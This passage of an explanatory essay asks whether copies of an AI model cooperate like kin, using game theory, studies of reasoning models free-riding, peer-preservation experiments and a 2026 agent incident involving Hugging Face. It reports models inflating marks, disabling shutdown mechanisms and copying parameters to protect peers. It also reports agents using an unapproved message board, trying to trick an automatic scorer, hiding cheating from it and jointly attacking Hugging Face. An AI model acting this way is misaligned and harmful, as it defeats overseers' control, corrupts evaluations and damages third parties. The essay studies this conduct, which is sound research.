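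*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024) found kin selection for feeding others without any such reward. The simulated agents had to survive and reproduce, and they could tell adults, infants and their own offspring apart. The selection emerged from the agents' births and deaths, whereas deployed copies of a model have no offspring to feed.

### Other reasons to help a copy

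Copies may still cooperate because they share a goal. For example, two copies repairing the same program both benefit from exchanging notes. But identical parameters don't guarantee a shared goal. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, the same network controlled players on opposing sides. Similarly, a motive such as "get my task marked correct" refers to a different task in each copy.

Copies may also cooperate because they reason alike. Take the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. Suppose a copy expects its partner to make the same choice with probability $m$. Its expected payoffs are

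$$\text{cooperate: } 3m, \qquad \text{defect: } m + 4(1-m) = 4 - 3m.$$

Cooperation looks better when $m$ exceeds 2/3. Many philosophers reject this reasoning because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, and defecting yields 1 more whatever the partner does. Copies may also choose differently if they have different information or if chance affects their answers.

Explicit reasoning does not reliably make models more cooperative. In a public goods game, players decide how much to put into a shared pot, which grows and is split equally among them. If there are four players and the pot doubles, a contribution of 10 returns 5 to each player, so the group gains 10 but the contributor loses 5. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less over repeated rounds. *Corrupted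 by Reasoning* (2025) also found that reasoning models became free-riders in such games.

A model can't reason that its partners will choose as it does because they are copies unless it knows that they are copies. One study in *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) tested the effect of this knowledge by having each model play a repeated public goods game with three other instances of itself, with the players' model names either given or left out. The players had the same parameters in both conditions, so a difference in contributions would have to come from what they believed about each other.

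A model can also cooperate because it was instructed to work as part of a team, or because it learned loyalty from human writing. Neither cause depends on shared parameters, so the model could cooperate in the same way with a different model or with a person.

### Protecting another model from shutdown

In 2026 Yujin Potter and colleagues reported in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that all eight models they tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes protected other AI models in violation of their instructions. Rates reached 99 per cent in some conditions.

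*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication by another team, describes the scenarios. In one, a model marks another agent's answers, and that agent will be shut down if its mark is low. In another, a model moves files off a server that is about to close. It is told to move only files updated in 2025 or later, but the file holding the other agent's parameters dates from 2024. Models inflated marks, disabled shutdown mechanisms and copied parameters to other servers. Dawn Song, who led the original research, said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting the other agent. The model learned about their relationship from documents it read during the task.

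Those documents gave the pair's history of working together a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Models protected even uncooperative agents, but they protected cooperative ones more. Relatedness would not explain that difference, because an agent's record of cooperation doesn't change its parameters.

In a more direct test, the replication kept the history the same but replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low mark. Across four models, protection of the human and the AI did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against a strong loyalty to AI in particular, but the test could have missed a smaller preference. With 50 runs in each of two conditions and true rates near one half, chance alone can produce a difference of almost 20 percentage points.

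The exact rates are also unstable. The replication's figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 points of the originals, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues had also rerun Gemini 3 Flash with their setup unchanged and got results that differed from their published ones.

Potter and colleagues suggested that the models may have learned from human writing to protect others, may be averse to harming other agents in general, or may show "something resembling AI solidarity" (Fortune, 2026). The models treated humans similarly, which favours the two broader explanations over AI solidarity. The Claude models openly refused some of the tasks and sometimes called the shutdown unethical, which also favours the broader explanations.

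The replication also tested when the behaviour appears during training, using OLMo-3-7B, a small model with public checkpoints. The combined rate of four kinds of misbehaviour was 16.3 per cent after training on example answers, 17.5 after training on preferences, and 15.1 in the final model. Copying parameters to another server fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, while pretending to comply rose from 0.7 to 5.0. Later training therefore changed the form of the behaviour more than its frequency. The researchers couldn't test the model before it was trained on example answers because it was not yet able to use tools, so the results don't separate the influence of ordinary human text from that of the examples.

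### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, in which they were supposed to work in isolation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

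About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the internal model as a research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete as instructed. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into in the required way. Agents with such tasks looked for a way to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. Once one agent learned something about the scorer, every other agent could use it.

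Agents hoped to find such information at Hugging Face. METR had AI agents classify the motives stated in the written reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The scorer was the main motive for around 60. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers, but it did not check the individual classifications in detail.

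A shared goal therefore explains much of the cooperation without appeal to kinship. The agents also seem to have paid more attention to shared tasks than to shared parameters. They called agents with the same task "exact duplicates" and formed teams with them, although most agents on the board were copies of the same model. One agent passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer later coordinated hundreds of others.

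Having the same parameters may have helped agents understand each other. METR noticed that they often grasped messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because similar models were working on similar problems. The agents also developed rules for who owned a job and who could stop it. When one agent proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for data, another vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. Other attempts at coordination ended in conflict.

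The agents formed a coalition in the sense that they worked together against a third party. But the three animals in the earlier example had to divide a prize of 6, so each gained by leaving one out, while information about the scorer could help every agent. METR saw little explicit trade and noticed no free-riding. The incident shows that a large alliance can form among agents with no ancestors that competed in alliances, though these agents didn't necessarily work out cooperation from nothing. They had human writing to draw on, and one researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases.

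### Sacrifice and solidarity

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others, which looks more like kin altruism. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left and pressured some agents by pointing out that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One agent reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

An agent needs very little concern for others to make such a sacrifice. Suppose it has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and giving that up to run an experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by 1 percentage point each. The others would gain three expected passes in total, and the agent would lose 0.02. It would be willing to volunteer even if it valued another agent's success at only 1 per cent of its own.

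By contrast, an agent that still had something to lose cancelled one of these experiments minutes before submitting its task, because the likely benefit did not justify the risk of failing. It had proposed the experiment itself and prepared to be the subject. An agent that valued every copy's success as much as its own would have compared only the total benefit and risk across all copies, regardless of whose task was at risk.

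In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people to what was happening, and none of those agents tried. Their silence could also look like loyalty to their own kind, but they mostly said that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no obvious way to do it. Some agents treated the message board as the authority to report to. METR also found that the agents tried to hide cheating mainly from the automatic scorer, and only rarely from people.

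Training may have encouraged this cooperation. METR notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had used unapproved message boards during training since May. If the messages helped agents score higher, training could have reinforced reading them. It would have reinforced writing them too if the writers also scored well, for example because others replied with useful answers. That would partly provide the missing connection between helping a copy and shaping the next version of the model. METR's agreed scope did not include how the behaviour arose. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the main model, so the alliance did not help preserve the parameters that most of its members shared.

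The deactivation also meant that METR couldn't run new tests on that model. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader objected that the investigators seemed unable to change one condition at a time and see how the agents responded. The reader also criticised the use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, because copies of it had taken part. METR itself warned that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying.

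Without such tests, we can't tell from the incident whether the agents had a lasting drive to help each other. A better experiment would give every agent a task it could complete and a chance to abandon that task to help someone else. Some agents would learn that they could help a copy of themselves, some a different model, and some a person. If agents gave up their tasks much more often for copies, even when the copies could do nothing for them in return, that would be evidence that they prefer to help copies of themselves.
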